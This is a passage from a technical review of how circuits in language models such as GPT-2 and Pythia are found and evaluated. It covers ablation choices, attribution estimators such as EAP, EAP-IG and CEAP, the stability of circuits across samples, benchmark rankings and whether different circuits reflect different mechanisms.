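Li and Janson regard this as evidence for their method, since the manual circuit came from a detailed study of the model and arguably contains the important parts. That argument is weaker for someone using optimal ablation to test the manual circuit, because it relies on the circuit being at least partly right. The conclusion from the compiled model also applies here, because a constant fitted to IOI prompts can preserve everything they have in common, including the fact that the next word should be a name. Optimal ablation is therefore a principled way to measure how well the model could do on this task without information from the ablated parts, but an analyst interested in how the model recognises the task still needs another method.

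The choice of ablation also matters outside circuit analysis. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject with an optimal constant instead of adding noise. At the prompt's last token, the best window of five attention layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, compared with 20.2% under noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% under noise, so the important layers stood out more clearly with the constant.

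### Ordinary sentences on which the circuit fails

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which the circuit differs most from the model. They used KL divergence, which doesn't involve dividing by the model's logit difference, so small denominators can't inflate it. They combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and ran the circuit on all million pairs, using resample ablation. In a second test, they used a million pairs in which the clean and corrupted prompts had the same place and object and differed only in the names, as in earlier work.

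| KL divergence | Freely mixed pairs | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.15 | 0.59 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 2.49 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 8.83 |

The average was almost nine times as high for freely mixed pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that Wang and colleagues explain the circuit only in terms of names and repetition, so if it works as described, it shouldn't depend on whether someone gives away a drink or a basketball. This is their reply to the possible objection that changing the place and object tests something the circuit was never meant to do.

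This dispute does not affect the matched pairs, and their maximum was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. One of the ten worst prompts had Alicia and Steven enjoying themselves at a hospital and ended with "Steven gave a kiss to". The model's top answer was "Alicia", but the circuit's was "Steven". In all ten, the circuit repeated the giver's name.

Wu and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover a failure like this one, because the reported logits show that the denominator was not small. The model gave "Alicia" a logit of 18.22. "Steven" was not among its top three answers, the third of which had 15.10, so the model's logit difference was at least 3.12, close to the average for the task. The circuit gave "Steven" 20.09 and "Alicia" at most 14.60, a difference of −5.49 or lower.

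Spoofing may explain some of the others. In three of the ten worst matched pairs, the corrupted prompt happened to contain the giver's name, so resampling could have inserted the wrong answer. The prompt about Alicia and Steven was not among those three, although its replacement activations could have pushed the circuit toward a wrong answer in less obvious ways. Rerunning the ten prompts with optimal constants would help separate the two explanations.

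The dataset has only eight objects, but "kiss" or "necklace" appeared in seven of the ten matched pairs on which the circuit did worst. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects may activate normally inactive parts of the model outside the circuit. They haven't identified those parts, and the circuit also did badly on some prompts about basketballs. A circuit can pass this test, since the one that completes a span of years never exceeded a divergence of 0.60 on matched pairs.

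Checking for rare failures takes more prompts than estimating an average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that an analyst needs 1,049 independent samples to be 95% sure that the 99.5th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Other researchers have developed formal hypothesis tests for circuits.

A circuit can also misrepresent a model by giving the correct answer where the model makes a mistake. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether IOI circuits reproduce GPT-2 small's errors. A circuit found with ACDC agreed with the model on only 9.3% of them. Giving errors half the weight in the search raised this to 37.0%, and searching on equal numbers of errors and correct answers raised it to 44.2%. Optimal ablation left large gaps on this task, so better replacement values alone were not enough. Changing the circuit helped more. Adding 63 combinations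 of head and token position to an IOI circuit raised its agreement with the model's errors on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%.

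## The greater-than circuit under different estimators and samples

Researchers tested the IOI circuit by keeping its parts fixed and varying how they scored it. Which parts a circuit includes also depends on how the analyst estimates each edge's importance and which prompts they average over. Researchers have measured both effects on several tasks, including "greater-than", in which a model completes a span of years.

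Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. Since many answers are right, they measured success with

probability difference = total probability of later years − total probability of the start year and earlier ones

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. The corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701, so almost any ending is valid, including nearly all of those up to 32.

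They then patched paths through the model by hand. In the circuit they found, attention heads in the middle layers pass the start year to the last four MLPs, which raise the probability of later years. When only this circuit received the real prompt and everything else received the corrupted one, the probability difference was 72.7%. When they swapped the two prompts, it fell to −36.6%.

### From patching to gradients

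In 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the patching score of every edge in a model. For GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts, EAP takes about 3,000 runs, while patching each edge individually would take 32 million.

Take one edge and let *a* be the vector it carries to the component at its end. If everything else keeps its clean value, the metric is a function M(a). Patching replaces the clean vector with the corrupted one, so the exact score is

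exact score = M(a_corrupted) − M(a_clean)

If M is close to a straight line between these two points, its gradient at the clean point, ∇M, is enough to predict the change:

M(a_corrupted) ≈ M(a_clean) + (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∇M(a_clean)

Subtracting M(a_clean) from both sides gives

EAP score = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∇M(a_clean)

The score is negative when corrupting the edge lowers the metric. Analysts usually rank edges by absolute value.

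The method needs only three passes per prompt, however many edges there are, because each component's input from the residual stream is the sum of earlier components' outputs. A small change in that sum has the same effect whichever component it came from, so all edges into one input share a gradient. One backward pass computes the gradients for every input, and two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, supply all the differences.

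The estimate fails where M bends. As with plain gradients for pixels, an edge scores 0 if the metric has levelled off at the clean value, even when patching the edge would lower the metric. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov addressed this in 2024 with EAP-IG, which borrows the averaging step from integrated gradients:

EAP-IG score = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · average of ∇M at K points between the two prompts

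The usual version, EAP-IG-inputs, moves the token embeddings in a straight line from one prompt to the other. EAP-IG-activations moves the internal activations instead. A variant called clean-corrupted needs less compute because it averages the gradient at only the two endpoints.

These estimates can be useful even when they are inaccurate. Makou and colleagues cite a result on a Python documentation task, where EAP scores accounted for only about 27% of the variation in exact patching scores. EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC did, because choosing edges only requires ranking them correctly.

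### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested how stable the resulting circuits are on three tasks (greater-than, IOI and subject-verb agreement) and three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version).

They began with single edges in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's EAP score across prompts often exceeded its mean, whereas for exact scores it was about half the mean. Estimating the mean with a standard error of 10% of its value therefore often takes at least 100 prompts with EAP, compared with about 25 with exact scores. The relative variation was higher partly because EAP scores were generally smaller than exact ones. Their standard deviations were smaller too, but not by as large a proportion as their means.

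They next studied whole circuits, which they found with EAP-IG. They used the bootstrap, which simulates collecting new data by drawing prompts from the existing dataset with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They made 100 such datasets, found a circuit from each, and compared every pair of circuits. They also tried freshly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

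| What varied | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than the choice of edges is to sampling noise. But the three averages cover different cases. The paraphrasing experiment did not include subject-verb agreement, the task on which the Llama circuits had errors of 0.7 to 0.8. For the five combinations of model and task that appear in all three experiments, the mean Jaccard indices are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, with errors of 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15. For these combinations, the gap between bootstrap samples and new datasets is wider than the published averages suggest, and the apparent advantage of paraphrasing in circuit error mostly disappears.

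The gap between the two experiments is also unexpected, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size and kind. A likely explanation is that the original dataset differed from the generated ones in size or content. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the mean error was 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with new datasets, a difference that is hard to attribute to resampling. The figure of 0.561 may therefore reflect the particular dataset as well as sampling noise.

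Greater-than was among the less stable tasks. Under the bootstrap, its mean index was 0.42 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.33 for the instruction-trained version. Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small had a perfect index of 1.00, but EAP-IG found a circuit with only one edge for that task.

### Seven circuits for one task

The analyst's settings also affected the circuits found. Méloux and colleagues found greater-than circuits in the instruction-trained Llama model using seven combinations of settings and compared each with the set's median circuit, shown in the first row below. The number of shared edges can be calculated from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

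| Estimator | Combining prompts | Replacement value | Edges | Shared with first row | Jaccard index | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | Sum | Mean | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| Clean-corrupted | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 0.20 |
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Sum | Mean for each position | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 0.41 |
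| EAP-IG-activations | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.20 |

Summing the scores ranks edges the same way as averaging them. Méloux and colleagues point to the last row, which differs from the first in two settings and gives an almost disjoint circuit. The second row changes only one of those settings, replacing the mean with the corrupted prompt. This only shrinks the circuit, since all 16 remaining edges were already among the first row's 28. Most of the disagreement appears when the median replaces the sum. An edge that matters a lot on a third of the prompts and not at all on the rest can have a large sum and a median of zero.

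Three shared edges are still far more than chance would give. In GPT-2 small, random circuits of 28 and 10 edges would share an edge less than 1% of the time, and this would be even rarer in the Llama model because its graph is larger.

The last column raises a more serious doubt about whether the circuits' edges have much influence on the output. The five circuits that take their replacement values from the corrupted prompt all have an error of 0.20, and their KL divergence from the full model is the same to two digits, although they range from 10 to 23 edges and some hardly overlap. Because such different circuits score the same, the replacement values may be producing most of the answers. Scoring a circuit with no edges would test this. If it also had an error of 0.20, the disagreement in the table would be among circuits that explain almost nothing.

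The problem is clearer on IOI. In the same model, the clean-corrupted circuit and the median circuit shared only one of the 14 edges found in either, a Jaccard index of 0.071. But the seven IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges each, and even the best one gave a different answer from the model on 69% of prompts. Since all of them reproduced the model's answers poorly, there is no particular reason to expect them to share edges.

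In Llama-3.2-1B without instruction training, one IOI circuit had 7 edges and another had 448, with an index of 0.016. The larger circuit contains all of the smaller one, since 7 shared edges out of 448 would give that figure. The index is low because the circuits differ so much in size.

Circuits with low error can also share few edges. In GPT-2 small, two IOI circuits, one with 5 edges and one with 20, had only one edge in common, although each differed from the model on just 10 or 11% of prompts. The question about replacement values applies here as well.

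In a summary for general readers, Méloux and colleagues claim more than the edge lists show. They suggest that two researchers studying the same model and task "could easily reach completely different conclusions". The two could certainly publish different lists, but whether their conclusions would differ depends on what the lists have in common.

Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The most frequent edge, from MLP 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, and the next, from MLP 9 to MLP 10, appeared in 89.1%. Both belong to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had worked out by hand. The third, in 83.9%, starts from an attention head that the manual circuit leaves out. About half of the 464 edges appeared in fewer than a tenth of the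 circuits. The circuits seem to share a small, stable core of edges, surrounded by a larger set that varies. The researchers raise this possibility themselves and note that the Jaccard index can't detect it because it treats all edges alike.

In another experiment, they corrupted prompts by adding Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, varying its strength from 0.01 to 5. The circuits found in GPT-2 small changed with the strength, and their overlap was most erratic at around 0.2. An analyst who uses a single noise level near 0.2 could therefore get a circuit that a slightly different level would not reproduce. Weak noise shows which edges respond to small disturbances and strong noise shows which edges carry the information at all, but analysts seldom choose a noise level with this difference in mind.

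### How stable is stable enough?

Méloux and colleagues recommend three checks:

- Rerun the whole search on at least 100 bootstrap samples, and report the mean Jaccard index between the circuits along with how much their error varies.
- Justify the settings, and if possible repeat the search under others. If a mechanism appears under only one combination, the report should disclose that.
- Vary the corruption, for instance by sweeping the noise level, instead of relying on one fixed version.

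They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index over the bootstrap samples is at least 0.8. Two circuits of 20 edges have to share at least 18 to reach that value. Of the eight circuits in their own bootstrap results, one for each combination of model and task, only the one-edge circuit for subject-verb agreement meets this threshold. The next highest mean index is 0.69.

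The threshold is much harder for small circuits to meet. Two three-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an index of 0.5, so only identical ones pass, whereas two circuits that each contain nearly the whole model pass automatically. A method could also get a perfect score by returning the same edges for every task. An index of 0.8 therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the circuit's size and error, and shows that an empty circuit does worse. With those checks, the index is a reasonable warning sign. The researchers say that a principled threshold would need wider discussion.

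### Weighting each step by the distance moved

Better estimates should remove some of the instability. Wu and colleagues traced part of it to the way EAP-IG averages gradients. EAP-IG moves the input from one prompt to the other in K equal steps, but an activation inside the network doesn't have to move in equal steps. It may hardly change during one and jump during the next. EAP-IG nevertheless gives every gradient the same weight:

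EAP-IG score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (total change in a) / K

Their alternative, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moved:

CEAP score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (change in a during step k)

The two formulas agree for pixels because each pixel changes by the same amount at every step. They can disagree for an edge in the middle of a network. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the output is the sum of two branches, A and B, and the input rises from 0 to 3.

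| Input | Change in A | Gradient for A | Change in B | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Branch A's largest change happens while its gradient is zero, so that change has no effect on the output. A therefore contributes 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, while B contributes 1. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG multiplies A's total change of 5/3 by its average gradient of 2/3, giving A a score of 10/9 and B a score of 1. An analyst who used EAP-IG to choose a single edge would keep A, even though B contributes more.

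Wu and colleagues prove that this can't happen with conductance. They show that when an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches in the same order as patching them one at a time. Integrated gradients can rank them differently, as the example shows.

The theorem covers only part of a transformer, because the residual stream is a sum that later layers transform in ways that are not additive. Building a circuit also changes the conditions that the scores apply to, because fixing the excluded edges at their corrupted values sends the remaining activations along a different path. Wu and colleagues use this change of path to explain why CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's.

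CEAP's circuits were generally more stable across samples than EAP-IG's. The researchers tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models on the same three tasks, and searched separately for each sentence template because templates can activate different circuits. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task, found a circuit from each set, and compared all six pairs of circuits at a range of sizes. Overall, CEAP's Jaccard indices were higher than EAP-IG's or about equal to them. The researchers plot the gain as curves and don't give a single figure for its size.

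A better estimator can remove only the noise that estimation adds. Exact scores also vary from prompt to prompt, so CEAP's scores would vary even if they matched the exact scores perfectly.

### A ranking that reverses

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up a benchmark to find out which estimator is best, with fixed prompts, fixed corrupted versions of those prompts, and a public leaderboard. The part on circuits covers IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. It also includes a small model that they trained to contain a known circuit.

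To keep the choice of threshold from deciding the outcome, they score a method across many circuit sizes. At ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, they compute

f = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference. The area under the curve of f rewards circuits that perform the task well. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 measures how far the circuits are from the model's own behaviour, so 0 is perfect. Methods based on attribution or on learning which edges to mask did best, and according to Makou and colleagues, EAP-IG-inputs had the best average.

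Makou and colleagues found the opposite when they compared EAP-IG with ACDC on a task in which Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a random sequence. In the four larger models, EAP-IG recovered 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79 to 99% at the same circuit size. The table gives average accuracy and the circuit size at which EAP-IG first recovered half of the full model's accuracy.

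| Model | ACDC | EAP-IG, same size | Size EAP-IG needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 42% | 24% | 1.5 times ACDC's |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 15% | 2 times |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 9% | 3 times |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 6% | 3 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 2% | 5 times |

Makou and colleagues attribute EAP-IG's weaker result to how it picks edges. It scores each edge separately and keeps the top ones, which may not connect into a working path from input to output. ACDC evaluates each removal by its effect on the remaining circuit. Their comparison therefore tests a selection rule along with an estimator, and a rule that discards dead ends, like the one Wu and colleagues used, might narrow the gap. ACDC also had an advantage because its search used the same kind of ablation as the final test. But it was slow, taking up to 3.5 hours for a single run on Pythia-1B.

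The benchmark's scoring probably explains some of the reversal too. Its scores are areas computed over the proportion of edges kept, so circuits with at least 20% of the edges make up 80% of the range, and those with at most 5% make up only 5% of it. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 10% and everything from 20% upward would be useless for finding a small circuit. Its distance from the model would still be just 0.15, the same as the average that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports on this benchmark for EAP with mean replacement in Llama 3.1. In the copying experiment, ACDC's circuits for Pythia-1.4B held about 3% of the edges, a size that hardly affects a benchmark score.

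The tests also differ in strictness. Accuracy on the copying task requires the right token to be the most likely of all, but a circuit can recover much of a logit difference between two answers without meeting that requirement. Neither result shows which method is better in general, so an analyst choosing between them should look for a comparison that uses the same circuit size and measure as the planned study.

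Researchers still commonly referred to the benchmark in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used it to test RelP, a replacement for the gradient step, and treated EAP and EAP-IG-inputs as the benchmark's two best attribution methods. In June, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* used the benchmark's classification of methods to study anchoring. The same month, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* objected that the benchmark tests only whether a method can locate a circuit, and proposed a separate one for explaining what the circuit's parts do.

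*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) offers some evidence that stability and faithfulness can improve together. It describes a competition on the benchmark in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well. One entry used bootstrap samples to choose its edges. Entrants competed on faithfulness, so these filters were useful because they improved it. An analyst who has already run the 100 resamples that Méloux and colleagues ask for could therefore use them to select edges as well as to report stability.

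## Copying circuits that differ in structure but not in function

Two circuits for the same behaviour may contain different edges without the model having two mechanisms. Many of the greater-than circuits, for example, differed around a common core. Makou and colleagues tested directly whether different edges imply different mechanisms. They kept the task fixed, changed only how common the words in the prompts were, and checked whether the resulting circuits could replace one another.

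### One task, five vocabularies

Each prompt has 21 tokens: five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The correct next word is the target. Because the words have no connected meaning, the model can only succeed by copying. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the last five, so the model has no repeated sequence to match.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training text. Each band had 703 lowercase words with the same mix of lengths. For a fifth condition, the control, they drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They used three fresh sets of prompts per condition and five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models chose the right word at least 92.9% of the time. The smallest did so 30–67% of the time, so its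 results are less reliable.

They found the circuits with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time. Once removed, an edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt for the rest of the search. The rule is

remove edge e if KL(model, circuit without e) − KL(model, circuit with e) < τ

where τ is the threshold. Makou and colleagues write the rule without the second term, but their finished circuits diverge from the model by more than 100 times τ, so the threshold must apply to the increase from each removal. They chose τ for each model on the control condition and used it for all five conditions.

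A greedy rule like this can turn a tiny difference between prompts into a different circuit. Suppose either of two heads can pass on the information the model needs, and τ is 0.0016. On one set of prompts, removing the first head's edge raises the divergence by 0.0015, so ACDC removes it. The second head is then the only route, so ACDC keeps its edge. On another set, the same removal raises the divergence by 0.0017, so ACDC keeps the first edge and can then remove the second. The two circuits contain different heads, although the model did the same thing on both sets of prompts.

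### Different edges, similar performance

The circuits did differ by frequency band:

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Edges found in all five conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 74% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 51% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 36% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 39% | 94% |
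| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 27% | 97% |

In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, because the circuits look specialized but there is little sign of it in their performance. An analyst who looked only at overlap and size could report that the models have special circuitry for rare words.

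Their main evidence is cross-condition transfer, which means running a circuit found under one condition on prompts from another. They began with the universal core, the edges found in all five conditions, then added a band's own edges and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions ÷ gain on the band's own prompts

In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the other bands, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point.

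The researchers define these added edges as those found in only one condition, but they probably added every edge in a band's circuit outside the universal core, including edges that two, three or four conditions share. In all five models the gain equals the entire gap between the universal core and the full circuit, yet they report elsewhere that single-condition edges contribute almost nothing. If they did add this wider set, the test shows that whole circuits transfer well, which is less surprising than the transfer of edges unique to one band.

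Another result supports the same conclusion without this ambiguity. In every model above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit. Only 1–2% of the edges found in a single condition reappeared in all three extractions from their own band, so most single-condition edges appear to be accidents of the search.

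The evidence rules out a large specialisation better than it rules out a small one. Circuits did 1.6 to 2.9 points better on their own band, a statistically significant advantage in all five models. Depending on the model, an advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the test could have missed smaller ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the advantage they found to resample ablation, because it disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation left the three largest models near chance, where no advantage could show. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was 4.8 to 6.9 points, which is larger than under resample ablation but not statistically significant.

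### Swapped activations and a task with two mechanisms

The researchers also tested the models without using the circuits. In an interchange intervention, they ran two prompts from different bands and replaced the residual stream at the last position of the first prompt with that of the second. If the model stores the answer in the same form for both bands, it should output the second prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did at most 0.4 percentage points better.

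These figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, usually a late one, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. By then the stream may already contain the answer, so a swap would transfer it regardless of how the model computed it. The result is good evidence that the bands represent the answer in the same way, but weak evidence that they compute it in the same way.

A method that never detects separate mechanisms would also report perfect transfer. To check for this, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating MLPs did the reverse.

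The circuit search gave a very different result on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had a mean Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly between extractions. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, and their accuracy on the other rule was 57.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two rules' answers. Transfer efficiency was −0.056, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms that are this separate. Whether it would detect partly separate ones in a pretrained model is still unknown.

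The researchers repeated the main analysis on subject-verb agreement, using three bands matched for word length. The prompts had a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Transfer efficiency was 94–99%, and a circuit's advantage on its own band was at most 1.9 points and significant only in Pythia-410M. Edges found in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But rarer words no longer led to larger circuits, and in Pythia-410M circuits from different bands overlapped more than circuits from the same band. These results support the finding that different circuits can perform alike, but they give little evidence that word frequency made the circuits different.

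### Keeping an edge or keeping everything a component sends

Makou and colleagues evaluated their circuits at edge level, so only the selected edges carried clean activations. They describe source-level evaluation as the usual practice. It is more permissive because it keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any of them.

The difference can be very large. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and an MLP, and the researchers count one edge between each pair of connected components. A head in the first layer has 392 outgoing edges, one to each of the 17 components in the 23 later layers and one to the final output. A circuit that selects one of these edges also gets the other 391 without selecting them.

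Source-level accuracy was 85 percentage points higher than edge-level accuracy for the universal core of Pythia-1.4B, and 22 points higher for the core of Pythia-70M. The core is deliberately incomplete. Source-level testing would inflate accuracy less for a full circuit, because its edge-level accuracy is already high. Source-level tests are still a poor way to compare circuits, because two circuits with different edges but the same source components will get the same score whether or not their selected edges perform the same function.

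### Why one behaviour can have many circuits

An edge-by-edge search can find circuits that differ in structure but not in function, partly because backup components, such as the backup name movers in the IOI circuit, give it more than one route to keep. McGrath and colleagues described the same backup behavior in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that the problem goes beyond backups. They searched for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 by gradient descent, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, a Jaccard index of 0.041. With all edges outside the circuit set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 100% of prompts. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, about half as many.

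Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the normal model, unlike backups, which become active only after damage. Their test doesn't establish this, because setting about 96% of the edges to zero is itself severe damage. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are vital or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit. In both cases, the second circuit could not simply take over from the first. An optimiser that can switch more than 32,000 edges on or off may also assemble a working circuit that the full model never uses.

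Méloux and colleagues avoided the uncertainty of such searches by enumerating every candidate in networks that compute simple logical functions. In the XOR network with 85 perfect circuits, they had first found the circuits and then interpreted them. They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. XOR can be computed in several ways, for example:

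- (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)
- (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

Both algorithms give the same output for every input, but their intermediate values differ. When x and y are both 1, the two intermediate steps give 1 in the first algorithm and 0 in the second. One might therefore expect an experiment inside the network to reveal which algorithm it uses.

The researchers matched neurons to the steps of an algorithm, overwrote those neurons with their values from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm's would. They tried two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm. With the 45,543 readings from the first approach, that makes 45,702 explanations of one small network, most of them incompatible.

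Across many trained networks, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one reading under the circuit-first approach. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because in these larger experiments the researchers examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Networks that compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, but the drop levelled off at about four functions.

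Interventions did not remove the non-identifiability here, although they are the standard remedy when observation alone can't distinguish between explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for both the parts it includes and the parts it leaves out.

The copying circuits differ mostly in their edges, whereas the XOR explanations differ in the algorithm, although Makou and colleagues present the copying results as evidence that the same problem persists in larger models. The parts the copying circuits share point to a single algorithm, in which some heads mark each word with the word before it and others use those marks to find what followed the repeated words last time. Makou and colleagues report that 85–100% of this mechanism was common to all conditions. Their results show that a list of edges is not unique, which is weaker than showing that the algorithm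 is unknowable.

### When different prompts do use different circuits

Wu, Tonin and Cevher varied the sentence pattern instead of the vocabulary and reached the opposite conclusion. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but barely between groups. Averaging over many prompts can hide differences between individual ones, which may explain why the earlier bootstrap study found a mean Jaccard index of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

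They also report one failed transfer. The circuits for two agreement prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", had 712 and 754 edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.126. The table shows how strongly each circuit favored the right verb form, measured as a difference in probability.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
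| Senators | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| Teachers | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise the last figure, where the borrowed circuit made the model prefer the wrong form, and warn that intervening on a circuit may backfire on an unfamiliar sentence. But everything outside the circuit was fixed at its value from the corrupted prompt, which is designed to favour the wrong form. A circuit with no edges would probably also have scored below zero, so the borrowed circuit may have carried too little information rather than pushed the model towards the wrong form. Transfer in the other direction mostly worked. A single pair of prompts can't show how common either outcome is.

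If a model wastes capacity on separate circuits, forcing most of its weights to zero might make it merge them. Wu and colleagues tested this on models trained to write code. When a model had to choose the right closing quotation mark, circuits for different templates overlapped with a mean Jaccard index of 0.312 in a sparse model and 0.369 in an ordinary model with a similar test loss. On a second coding task, the figures were 0.392 and 0.393. Sparser models did show more overlap between templates, but circuits for unrelated tasks also overlapped more, so each remaining part may simply have been used for more tasks.

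*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) examines both which heads take part in a circuit and what those heads receive. For each head that attends from one token to another, the method splits the outputs of earlier components into separate directions, then removes the most influential pieces, called signals, until the head's attention falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that sent those signals traces a circuit from one run of the model, without a corrupted prompt.

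In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits formed two clusters that matched the order of the names ("Mary and John … John" or "John and Mary … John"). In Pythia-160M, they formed more numerous, smaller clusters that followed the wording of the sentence. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported subtle differences between the two name orders in GPT-2 small.

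Both clusters in GPT-2 small include the same name mover head, but the head receives different signals in each. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the name mover uses that mark to identify it. When the right name comes first, this mark can't identify it, and the name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model generated the descriptions of these signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a test of whether the description fitted better than chance. The clustering is the firmer result because it doesn't depend on those descriptions.

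### Telling the two situations apart

These findings are compatible. Replacing a common word with a rare one leaves the copying rule unchanged, while reversing two names changes which cues identify the answer. A model has more reason to use a different route in the second case. But apart from the single pair of agreement prompts, the studies of templates did not test whether the circuits could replace one another. The test that Makou and colleagues used for word frequency would fill this gap. An analyst would extract several circuits for each name order, evaluate them at edge level on both orders, and compare the results with these predictions:

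| Experiment | One shared mechanism | Two mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
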